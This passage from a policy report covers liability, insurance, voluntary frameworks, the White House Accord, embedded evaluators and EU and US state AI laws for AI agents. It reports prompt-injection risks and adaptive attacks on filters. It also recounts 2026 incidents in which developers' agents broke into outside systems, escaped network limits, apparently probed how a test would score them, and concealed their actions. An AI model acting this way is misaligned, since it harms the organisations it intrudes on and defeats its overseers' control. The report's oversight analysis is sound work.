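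Real courts won't have those two numbers. The victim has to show that the guardrail existed, what it would have cost, how much less useful it would have made the agent, and how much harm it would have prevented. Estimates of the harm prevented depend on attack tests that the victim may not have and the developer can dispute. Until courts have decided enough cases, developers can't predict what level of robustness will protect them from liability, and some will guess too low.

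A widely accepted standard would help both sides. Trout and colleagues expect US courts to look to the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, because it is free and comes from a public body. They warn that a certificate will almost never decide a case by itself, though the records a company keeps to earn one may help its defence.

Under negligence law, a developer that has taken every worthwhile precaution owes nothing for attacks that still get past its guardrails. This is reasonable if the aim is to encourage precautions, but it means that some victims go without compensation even when the law works well.

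### How an insurer could price a guardrail

An insurer that has to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to find out which guardrails work. Trout and colleagues propose that the insurer first estimate the expected loss, using attack tests and data on how much customers use the agent. The insurer would then adjust the price for the system's safeguards, its sector and the risk that many customers suffer losses at once.

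Suppose the refund agent faces 1,000 fraudulent requests a year, of which 2% succeed, and each success costs £300. The expected loss is £6,000. A £50 cap on each refund would cut that to £1,000, so an insurer could offer a discount of up to £5,000. A better filter that halves the success rate would save £3,000 without the cap but only £500 with it. If the insurer passed these savings on as discounts, the shop could compare them with the price of each guardrail.

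These figures are hard to obtain for a real agent, and because attackers adapt, last year's claims may be a poor guide to next year's. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) argues that earlier proposals for insuring agents left out how to estimate losses. It tries to derive them from an agent's observed behaviour, the place where it works and what its customers stand to lose. Trout and colleagues concede that insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse of AI. This is a serious limitation for guardrails, since criminals write many of the attacks.

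Most insurers don't yet price agents separately. Trout and colleagues estimate that, in March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in policies that don't mention AI but may cover its harms. A shop with this "silent" cover gets no discount for setting a spending cap, and may have to argue with its insurer about whether the policy applies.

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from coverage under general business liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions. An exclusion makes a policy clearer, but the shop then has to bear the loss or buy separate cover.

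*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, older policies and exclusions. Among the 461 combinations where insurers had taken a visible position, they claimed to cover the threat in 52.7%, were silent in 27.5% and excluded it in 19.7%. The paper relies on public materials, including marketing pages, and treats the 52.7% as an upper limit. Some insurance is designed for agents, including a policy from AIUC with limits of up to $50 million that depends on an audit against AIUC-1. According to Trout and colleagues, the largest deployments will need ten to a hundred times as much cover.

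An agent that reads private data, takes in untrusted text and can send information out is open to data theft through prompt injection. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and none of the products in the comparison expressly covered or excluded it. Leung and colleagues suggest that insurers first ask customers to remove one of the three abilities, as a fire insurer might ask for sprinklers.

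Insurers have improved safety this way before. American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and came to require its mark as a condition of cover. Government mandates also played a part. Building codes later required certified sprinklers and materials, and workplace injuries fell after laws made compensation insurance compulsory, a decline that Trout and colleagues also credit to insurers.

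### Losses that arrive together

Insurance works best when only a few customers suffer losses each year. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1% annual chance of losing £1 million to a failure of its agent. The insurer expects to pay £10 million a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of more than 20 claims in a year is below 1 in 500, so £20 million is nearly always enough.

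If all the shops instead rent the same model, one flaw can break every agent on the same day. The expected cost is still £10 million a year, but it now comes from a 1% chance of losing £1 billion. An insurer would need to hold far more capital to promise payment, and would have to charge for holding it. This is a realistic worry, because Trout and colleagues report that three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. Leung and colleagues found no insurance product that covers losses across many customers when a shared model fails.

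Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures of the underlying model for now. This would protect the insurer but leave the shops without cover when a model failure affects them all at once. The exclusion would also be hard to apply. If the refund agent pays a fraudster, the fault may lie with the model, with the shop's failure to set a limit, or with both, and without detailed logs it may be impossible to tell which.

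One proposal for larger disasters combines a mutual fund owned by frontier developers, bonds that spread the risk among investors, and government support for losses above what private insurers can bear. Its proponents think private insurers could manage losses in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with difficulty. Above that, taxpayers would carry much of the risk, and developers might take less care unless the price they paid for government protection depended on how safe their systems were.

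An insurer also charges only for losses it may have to pay. If a stranger harmed by an agent has no claim against the shop or the developer, the risk of that harm doesn't raise either one's premium, and neither gets a discount for a guardrail that would prevent it.

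## Safety standards that developers set for themselves

A developer can hold its agents to a standard even when no customer, court or insurer gives it a financial reason to. A voluntary standard is a safety requirement that a company adopts without a legal duty. Frontier developers have written their own since 2023, and six companies signed a joint one at the White House in September 2026.

### How a safety framework works

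Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, a document that sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Under the edition of April 2025, a new model goes through roughly these steps:

1. The framework defines capability thresholds. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could carry out attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. It reaches "Critical" if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
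2. OpenAI tests the model and estimates which thresholds it has reached.
3. Each threshold triggers safeguards. A High model needs them before release, and a Critical one needs them while OpenAI is still developing it.
4. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

OpenAI therefore writes the rule, checks its own compliance and decides what happens after a breach. It can also change the rule. The 2025 edition allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and judges that it won't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

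Safety frameworks have changed what developers build. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for helping people make weapons. These protections, which no law required, included constitutional classifiers, filters that Anthropic trained on written rules.

These thresholds concern catastrophes, though. A model that a fraudster can trick into giving a £40 refund crosses none of them, even if ten thousand shops use it. A developer can therefore faithfully apply a strict framework that sets no limit on how often fraudsters may succeed.

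Anthropic's policy originally committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, but it dropped that unconditional pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A serious argument for the change is that less careful developers may take the lead if one careful developer stops alone, and the race models give that worry some support. But the condition removes the pledge when competition is closest and the temptation to cut corners is strongest. Unless somebody outside the company measures the lead, Anthropic also judges for itself whether the pledge applies.

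### What companies promised in 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. These included testing models before release with outside help, protecting the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and letting outsiders report vulnerabilities. Nine more companies joined later. The commitments carried no penalties for breaking them.

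Ben Buchanan, who helped write the pledge, told Sanger (2026) that the Biden administration knew in 2023 that voluntary pledges wouldn't be enough. Biden later issued an executive order, which Trump revoked after taking office. The order had created a small institute to write standards and test models before release. The institute still exists under a new name, but Sanger says it plays only a minor role.

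*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies' compliance based on what each had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it gets a zero. Keeping some security details secret is sensible, but when a company publishes nothing, outsiders can't distinguish it from a company with no security. They can't check its promises, so those promises give the public little protection.

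The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, rates companies differently. For its AI Safety Index, it gathers evidence on dozens of indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to governance. A panel of independent experts grades each company in each area, and the institute averages the grades. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got grades in the D range. The grades depend on the experts' judgement and on what companies disclose, and they predate the events of 2026. They are also too broad to help a shop choose a refund agent, since a company could have good governance and a model that can be tricked by a planted courier's note.

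### Incidents and pauses in 2026

During 2026 the developers' own agents repeatedly went where they had no permission to go. No hostile user caused the following incidents:

| When | Developer | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April, disclosed 30 July | Anthropic | Models broke into three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests | Anthropic halted external security tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks |
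| 11–13 July | OpenAI | Agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| 20 September | OpenAI | An agent in training got past its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot | OpenAI stopped the training run and announced a wider pause for its most capable models |
| Reported in October | Anthropic | A test model submitted visa applications | A US government task force told companies to report and fix such behaviour |

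METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigated the Hugging Face break-in and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test would score the agents. Anthropic describes its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces OpenAI's September pause to the incident of 20 September, while the Associated Press ties it to summer incidents in which agents probed US government websites.

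The developers' monitoring did poorly. Sanger writes that companies discovered virtually all of these cases after the fact. Some of the organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into never noticed, according to PYMNTS. The list is probably incomplete. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control. That number is an allegation that no court has tested.

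In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Sanger writes that it showed high levels of what OpenAI calls deception, including covering up its actions. He also writes that OpenAI ended work on the model, which goes further than cancelling a release.

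These decisions are the best evidence for leaving standards to developers. Both companies accepted that a pause would delay their products while rivals kept working. Anthropic had dropped its unconditional pledge six months earlier, so it didn't pause to keep that promise.

This evidence has limits. The companies paused training after agents had already entered other people's systems, so the pauses limited further harm but did not prevent the first. Each company decided what to stop and when to start again. Both also faced intense publicity and calls for regulation, and nobody can tell how cautious they would have been without that pressure. The decision to shelve Astra is stronger evidence, because the failure that prompted it appeared in internal tests before any customer had the model. But that decision also came within weeks of OpenAI's worst publicity. A better test of self-regulation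 would be whether a developer gives up a profitable release when few people are paying attention, though outsiders would have difficulty finding such a case.

### Four layers without penalties

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that a separate order that day directed officials to use the term in their correspondence.

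An analysis on Mondaq sets out the Accord's four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemistry, and for models that hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls and monitoring work as intended.
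4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure that the company acts on them.

In the Hugging Face break-in, the first layer should have detected the agents' escape, and the second should have found out beforehand whether the alarm was broken. The third would catch an internal team that was too lenient, and the fourth would stop managers from ignoring the auditor to meet a release date. Banks and public companies already use this arrangement for financial risks.

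The Accord imposes no penalties, names no auditors and doesn't require companies to publish what the auditors find. It also doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how an auditor should test. Trump called it "morally binding". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, defended it as far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never come. He is right that the alternative was slow, since Xi Jinping's state visit the week before had produced only a plan for American and Chinese experts to start talking.

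Sanger credits the Accord with going beyond the 2023 commitments by embedding outside experts who can blow the whistle. The third layer, as the lawyers summarise it, requires less, since an auditor can do an assessment without working inside the company. Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the promise to embed evaluators.

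The Accord's brevity is partly a strength. Mondaq's analysis argues that requiring working controls and independent tests may age better than detailed rules about how to build a model. An independent test remains useful even after new attacks make a specified filter obsolete, which can happen within months. The Accord also says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time, so it could serve as a first draft of that law.

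But flexible wording allows weak audits as well as good ones. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of vastly different rigour. Her example is a firm that accepts a narrow scope, reports favourably and helped design the controls it reviewed. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments, so she would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but her objection holds because nothing in the Accord rules out her example.

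A lenient auditor could test a guardrail only against a fixed list of attacks. The PIGuard filter blocked every attack in Ma and colleagues' static test but let some through once the attacker adapted. The Accord doesn't specify how capable the auditor's attacker must be or how many attempts it gets. The dangers it lists also involve weapons and models that hack, so an auditor could reasonably treat a fraudulent refund as outside the audit's scope.

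### The first evaluators

The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials whom Trump appointed in October, now follows the Accord's progress. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), two officials run a working group on the Accord, and another will build a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The group discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

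The force had already sent developers a stern message after a State Department spokesman described the visa applications. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the message a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. In it, the force warned that the government wouldn't tolerate delayed notification, but Stan mentions no penalty for delays.

Anthropic appointed METR as its main evaluator the same day the force first met. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team would get employee-level access and publish its risk assessments. Six METR staff have company computers and office space, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can see roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged information and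 the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted material.

Those are good terms, but only METR has them. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest. Evaluators in that tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish, so Anthropic could in principle keep an embarrassing finding private.

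OpenAI followed on 16 November with four evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes over access or findings. ITPro describes the four assignments:

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it |
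| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of trained models |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training to help debug and align them |

Goodfire's work looks less like an audit than the others. Goodfire will publish what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and it may help shape the models it examines. Desai's warning applies if anyone later presents that work as an independent assessment.

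In September Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", and critics think this programme falls well short of that. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee contacts Apollo without OpenAI's advance approval, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may well deter an engineer who wants to report a hidden problem.

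OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The public radio report also mentions that OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, and who later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

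Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators. He finds it plausible that the programme meets the Accord, but not that it meets Altman's pledge. If he is right, a company can comply with the Accord while giving auditors much less access than its chief executive publicly promised.

Both companies choose who reviews them. There is also no agreed system for funding independent evaluation, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges. Anthropic and Accenture, a consultancy that helps businesses deploy AI, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. That could produce far more evaluators than charities can afford. However, a consultancy whose clients want to use AI has commercial reasons to avoid a damning report about a leading supplier.

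On 3 December the task force met the Accord's signatories and announced the first deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

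Companies will hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may start with little to audit against. The board committees will meet about a month after the hiring, when few auditors could have finished a serious investigation, so the first review of compliance will probably depend heavily on what the companies report about themselves. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, so compliance will show little if those standards are weak.

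Anthropic mentioned the Accord when it announced METR's role, and OpenAI presented its four evaluators as support for its Accord commitments. The White House statement, as Reuters reported it, did not name an auditor for any signatory.

### Guidance written for agents

Unlike the Accord, which deals with frontier models, three voluntary government efforts deal directly with agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. The initiative was set up to produce standards, so at its launch it did not give companies a level of resistance to attack to meet.

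A NIST test shows why such a level must specify the attacker. In January 2025, NIST's AI safety institute published the results of attacks on an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new one, which the testers developed for that model, succeeded 81% of the time. A standard based on the old attacks would therefore have understated the attack success rate by a factor of about seven. Repeated attempts also raised average success across five malicious tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

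The May 2026 guidance from the six cybersecurity agencies, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, addresses resistance to attacks through the design of the whole system. It recommends overlapping defences and limiting agents to low-risk tasks, so that a successful attack does little harm.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It asks organisations to limit risks in advance, keep people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly. Its most useful measures against attack are limits on an agent's tools and data, and testing before and after deployment. A shop following the framework would restrict its agent's refund tool, decide which refunds need a manager's approval, and test whether the agent obeys the refund policy.

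Advice like this would prevent some of the worst mistakes, such as giving a refund agent the finance team's credentials. The shop would still have to decide how skilled its test attacker should be, how many attempts to allow and how many may succeed. A private standard comes closer to setting a pass mark. Desai reports that AIUC and the AICPA, a professional body for American accountants, have announced a joint service that combines an established examination of a company's security controls with AIUC-1 certification and its quarterly tests. An agent that attackers had learned to defeat in March could then lose its certificate in June, if the testers' attacks had improved too.

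Few agents come with the evidence a buyer would need to judge them against any of these standards. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents, with 45 fields of information on each drawn from public sources and correspondence with developers. The team found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents that worked with a high degree of independence.

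The index, like the scores for the 2023 commitments, measures what developers disclose, so some of the other 25 may test their agents thoroughly in private. The data also stop at the end of 2025, before the Accord and most of the guidance. But a public evaluation of the underlying model can't replace an evaluation of the agent, because a company can connect a well-tested model to badly chosen tools.

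The Accord doesn't cover most of those companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the Accord's controls don't appear to apply to the broader AI industry. A software company that rents a signatory's model and sells refund agents to shops has made no promise to the White House, even though it may be the one that decides whether the agent has a spending cap.

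## Safety standards required by law

A mandated standard is a safety requirement that the law imposes and a public authority can enforce. It can bind a company that has made no promises to the White House, such as one that rents a frontier model and sells refund agents to shops. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed AI safety laws, but as of December 2026, no duty in force under these laws sets a level of attack that a refund agent must withstand.

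### The parts of a mandate

A law that sets a safety standard must specify who it covers, what they must show, who checks, and what happens after a breach. Suppose a law limits how much a refund agent may pay out in a day before a person reviews its decisions. Legislators could impose the limit on the frontier developer that supplies the model, the company that built the agent, or the shop that uses it. Choosing the frontier developer would be a mistake, because it has no access to the payment software that enforces the limit. The shop might have to show the limit's setting and a record of a test in which someone tried to exceed it. The shop's own staff, a hired auditor, or a public inspector could check this evidence. After a breach, the regulator could fine the shop or order it to switch the agent off.

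Fines have to be larger when checking is weaker. The developer in the earlier example saves 6 by leaving out a guardrail that costs 10 and would bring in only 4. A fine changes that decision only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds 6. The fine therefore has to exceed 60 if inspectors catch one offender in ten, or 12 if audits catch half.

### Techniques, test results and documented processes

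A law can prescribe a technique, set a test result, or require a documented process. Here is how each might apply to the refund agent:

| Type of rule | Example for the refund agent | What an inspector does | How a weak agent could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | A classifier must screen all outside text | Confirms that the classifier is running | Attackers have learned to get past that classifier |
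| Test result | An adaptive attacker with 50 attempts per scenario may succeed in at most 2 of 100 scenarios | Runs the test or reviews it | The test attacker is less skilled than real ones |
| Documented process | The shop must assess the risk of fraud, choose guardrails, test them and record failures | Reads the records | The records are complete and describe a poor guardrail |

A shop could satisfy the classifier rule with PIGuard, even though an adaptive attacker got past it in Ma and colleagues' tests. Prescribing a technique makes more sense when the technique guarantees a result. For example, a rule that the payment software must enforce a daily cap would still make sense even if attackers found new ways to deceive the model.

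A rule about test results leaves the shop free to choose its guardrails, but it needs a large test. An agent that an attacker can truly break in 5% of scenarios would still pass the test in the table about 12% of the time by luck. An agent with a true rate of exactly 2%, which the rule is meant to allow, would fail about a third of the time. Testing more scenarios would make both errors less likely but would cost more. The rule would also need a limit on refusals of honest customers.

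Process rules suit dangers that legislators haven't thought of, because they require the company to look for dangers itself. They are also the easiest rules to satisfy with paperwork alone. A company might comply in full by measuring a 30% attack success rate, recording it and having a manager accept it.

For this agent, the best combination is probably a prescribed cap, an attack test for whatever the cap allows, and a duty to record and report failures. Existing AI laws mostly impose the third type of requirement.

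### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring resistance to attack. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout their life. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider (the company that develops the system or puts its name on it) must take measures against poisoned training data, components that have been tampered with, and inputs designed to make the model err.

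This rule governs results but sets no threshold. An "appropriate" level could mean that an attacker succeeds in 1% of scenarios or 10%, with five attempts or five hundred. The Act requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks, and a provider that follows official European technical standards is presumed to comply, so any threshold will probably come from engineers on standards committees. In the meantime, Article 13 helps buyers by requiring the instructions to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested for. For most high-risk uses, the provider checks its own compliance before the sale, and national authorities can investigate afterwards. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

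The Act's high-risk duties do not bind anyone yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Separate duties already apply to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure from intruders. The article does not set an attack success rate above which the provider may not sell the model.

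The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, which is large enough to matter even if the chance of being caught is modest.

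### Where an agent falls under the Act

The Act has no category for agents. It classifies systems by their intended use, and paying refunds isn't on the list of high-risk uses. The company that built the agent has to design it so that customers know they are dealing with a machine, but Article 15 won't apply to the agent even after December 2027. If the shop also lets the agent score customers' creditworthiness before offering instalments, that use is high-risk, as is ranking job applicants. The classification depends more on the field an agent works in than on how much damage it could do if deceived, so it is a poor fit for software whose danger depends largely on its permissions.

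General-purpose assistants are harder to classify because the Act's text supports two readings. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider describes in its instructions and advertising. On a narrow reading, an assistant sold for "office tasks" isn't high-risk. An employer who uses it to reject applicants changes its purpose and so takes on the provider's duties, despite being unable to retrain the model. On a broad reading, a provider that advertises an agent for almost any task and doesn't exclude hiring intends it for hiring too, which could make nearly every general assistant high-risk.

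It is also unclear how far Article 15 covers deception. A stranger who plants an instruction in a courier's note is plainly an unauthorised third party, but a customer who lies about a broken kettle is an authorised user, and it is debatable whether accepting a plausible lie counts as a system vulnerability.

The model that the refund agent runs on may still fall under Article 55. Systemic risk in the Act includes harm to public safety or society that can spread at scale, so a flaw in one model that let fraudsters steal from ten thousand shops might qualify, though a single bad refund wouldn't.

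### Three American states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to frontier developers, and most of their duties fall only on those earning more than $500 million a year. Developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar, except that Illinois requires audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the laws together set a de facto national standard, since developers sell the same models everywhere.

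| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
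| Guardrails must withstand a set level of attack | No | No | No |

SB 53 requires AI developers to produce safety plans, called frameworks, and reports. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the legislature's explanation that the law is meant to create transparency, and that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. A framework's cybersecurity section covers the theft of model weights, which has little to do with planted text. The law does make a developer's own promises enforceable, because a company can be fined for ignoring the framework it published. But a developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the change and the reason for it, so the law wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from dropping its unconditional pledge to pause.

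The RAISE Act, as amended, also relies on plans and reports. Its shorter deadline gives officials a better chance to act while an incident is still happening. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the act with SB 53 as a disclosure law and describes Illinois as having moved on to independent verification.

From 2028, large developers in Illinois will need an annual audit by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a compliance audit and says the other two states have no equivalent. The auditor checks whether the developer does what its framework and the law require. A competent auditor should find out if a developer promised monthly attack tests in its framework but ran only four all year, but will have little to measure against if the developer promised only "appropriate"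 testing. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists duties to give auditors access and publish results, so outsiders should at least be able to tell whether a developer's promises were specific or vague.

The penalties look small beside Europe's. In Illinois, the penalty for a first violation is at most 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to the audit, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Publicity and the risk of a lawsuit may worry developers more than the penalties do.

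All three laws aim to prevent catastrophes, which SB 53 defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A million fraudulent refunds of £40 would total £40 million, far below that threshold. The laws therefore do almost nothing to protect the shop directly, although they may lead a developer to test its models more thoroughly and so sell the shop a better one.

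### Two interventions in the summer of 2026

No US law lets the federal government approve or reject an AI model before release. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order allowing officials to vet advanced models for up to a month before release, though developers could decline, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. Ten days later, the government used a compulsory power that Congress had created for a different purpose.

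On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals unless it got a licence. Fable was the version for the general public, with safeguards against its use in hacking, and Mythos was the same model with some of those safeguards lifted. The order relied on export control law. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the commerce secretary's letter cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The letter didn't explain why these models needed restricting.

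The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department had lifted the restrictions by 1 July, still without an explanation.

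Anthropic believed that a jailbreak of Fable had prompted the order. It called the jailbreak narrow and warned that recalling models on such grounds would halt new releases across the industry. That argument is hard to dispute because testers have found ways past the guardrails of every leading model, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in making it. What triggered the order remains uncertain. Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that one security researcher who saw the jailbreak work regarded it as defensive research, and that a report based on a single source attributed the order to fears about access by a China-linked group.

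Hoefer's larger concern is that the department was using enforcement to decide what counts as an export, with no draft rule for anyone to comment on. Export rules were written for handing over an identifiable item, and it isn't obvious what someone exports when a person abroad types a question into a model running in Virginia. A developer that wanted to avoid the same order couldn't look up how robust its guardrails had to be.

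OpenAI faced a milder version of this two weeks later. It showed officials its plans for GPT-5.6 and, at their request, began with a preview for a small group of partners whose names it shared with the government. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* cites a Bloomberg report that there were 20 partners. OpenAI described a request and cited no order or statute, so the legal basis appears to have been its own consent, which it gave while its main rival's best models were offline. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI expected wider release within weeks and didn't want this kind of process to become the "long-term default".

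In its response, Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

### Bills before Congress

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July, would create such a process. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that grow with a developer's size:

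1. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations publishes a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and reports critical safety incidents.
2. A company that also has over $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years publishes a safety framework, follows it and pays for an annual audit.
3. At $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it must also retain a federally licensed verification organisation, which judges whether its safeguards are adequate and can see unredacted records at any time.

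Safeguards count as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard requires more than checking paperwork, but it doesn't test whether safeguards resist attack, and two honest assessors could easily disagree about whether safeguards meet it.

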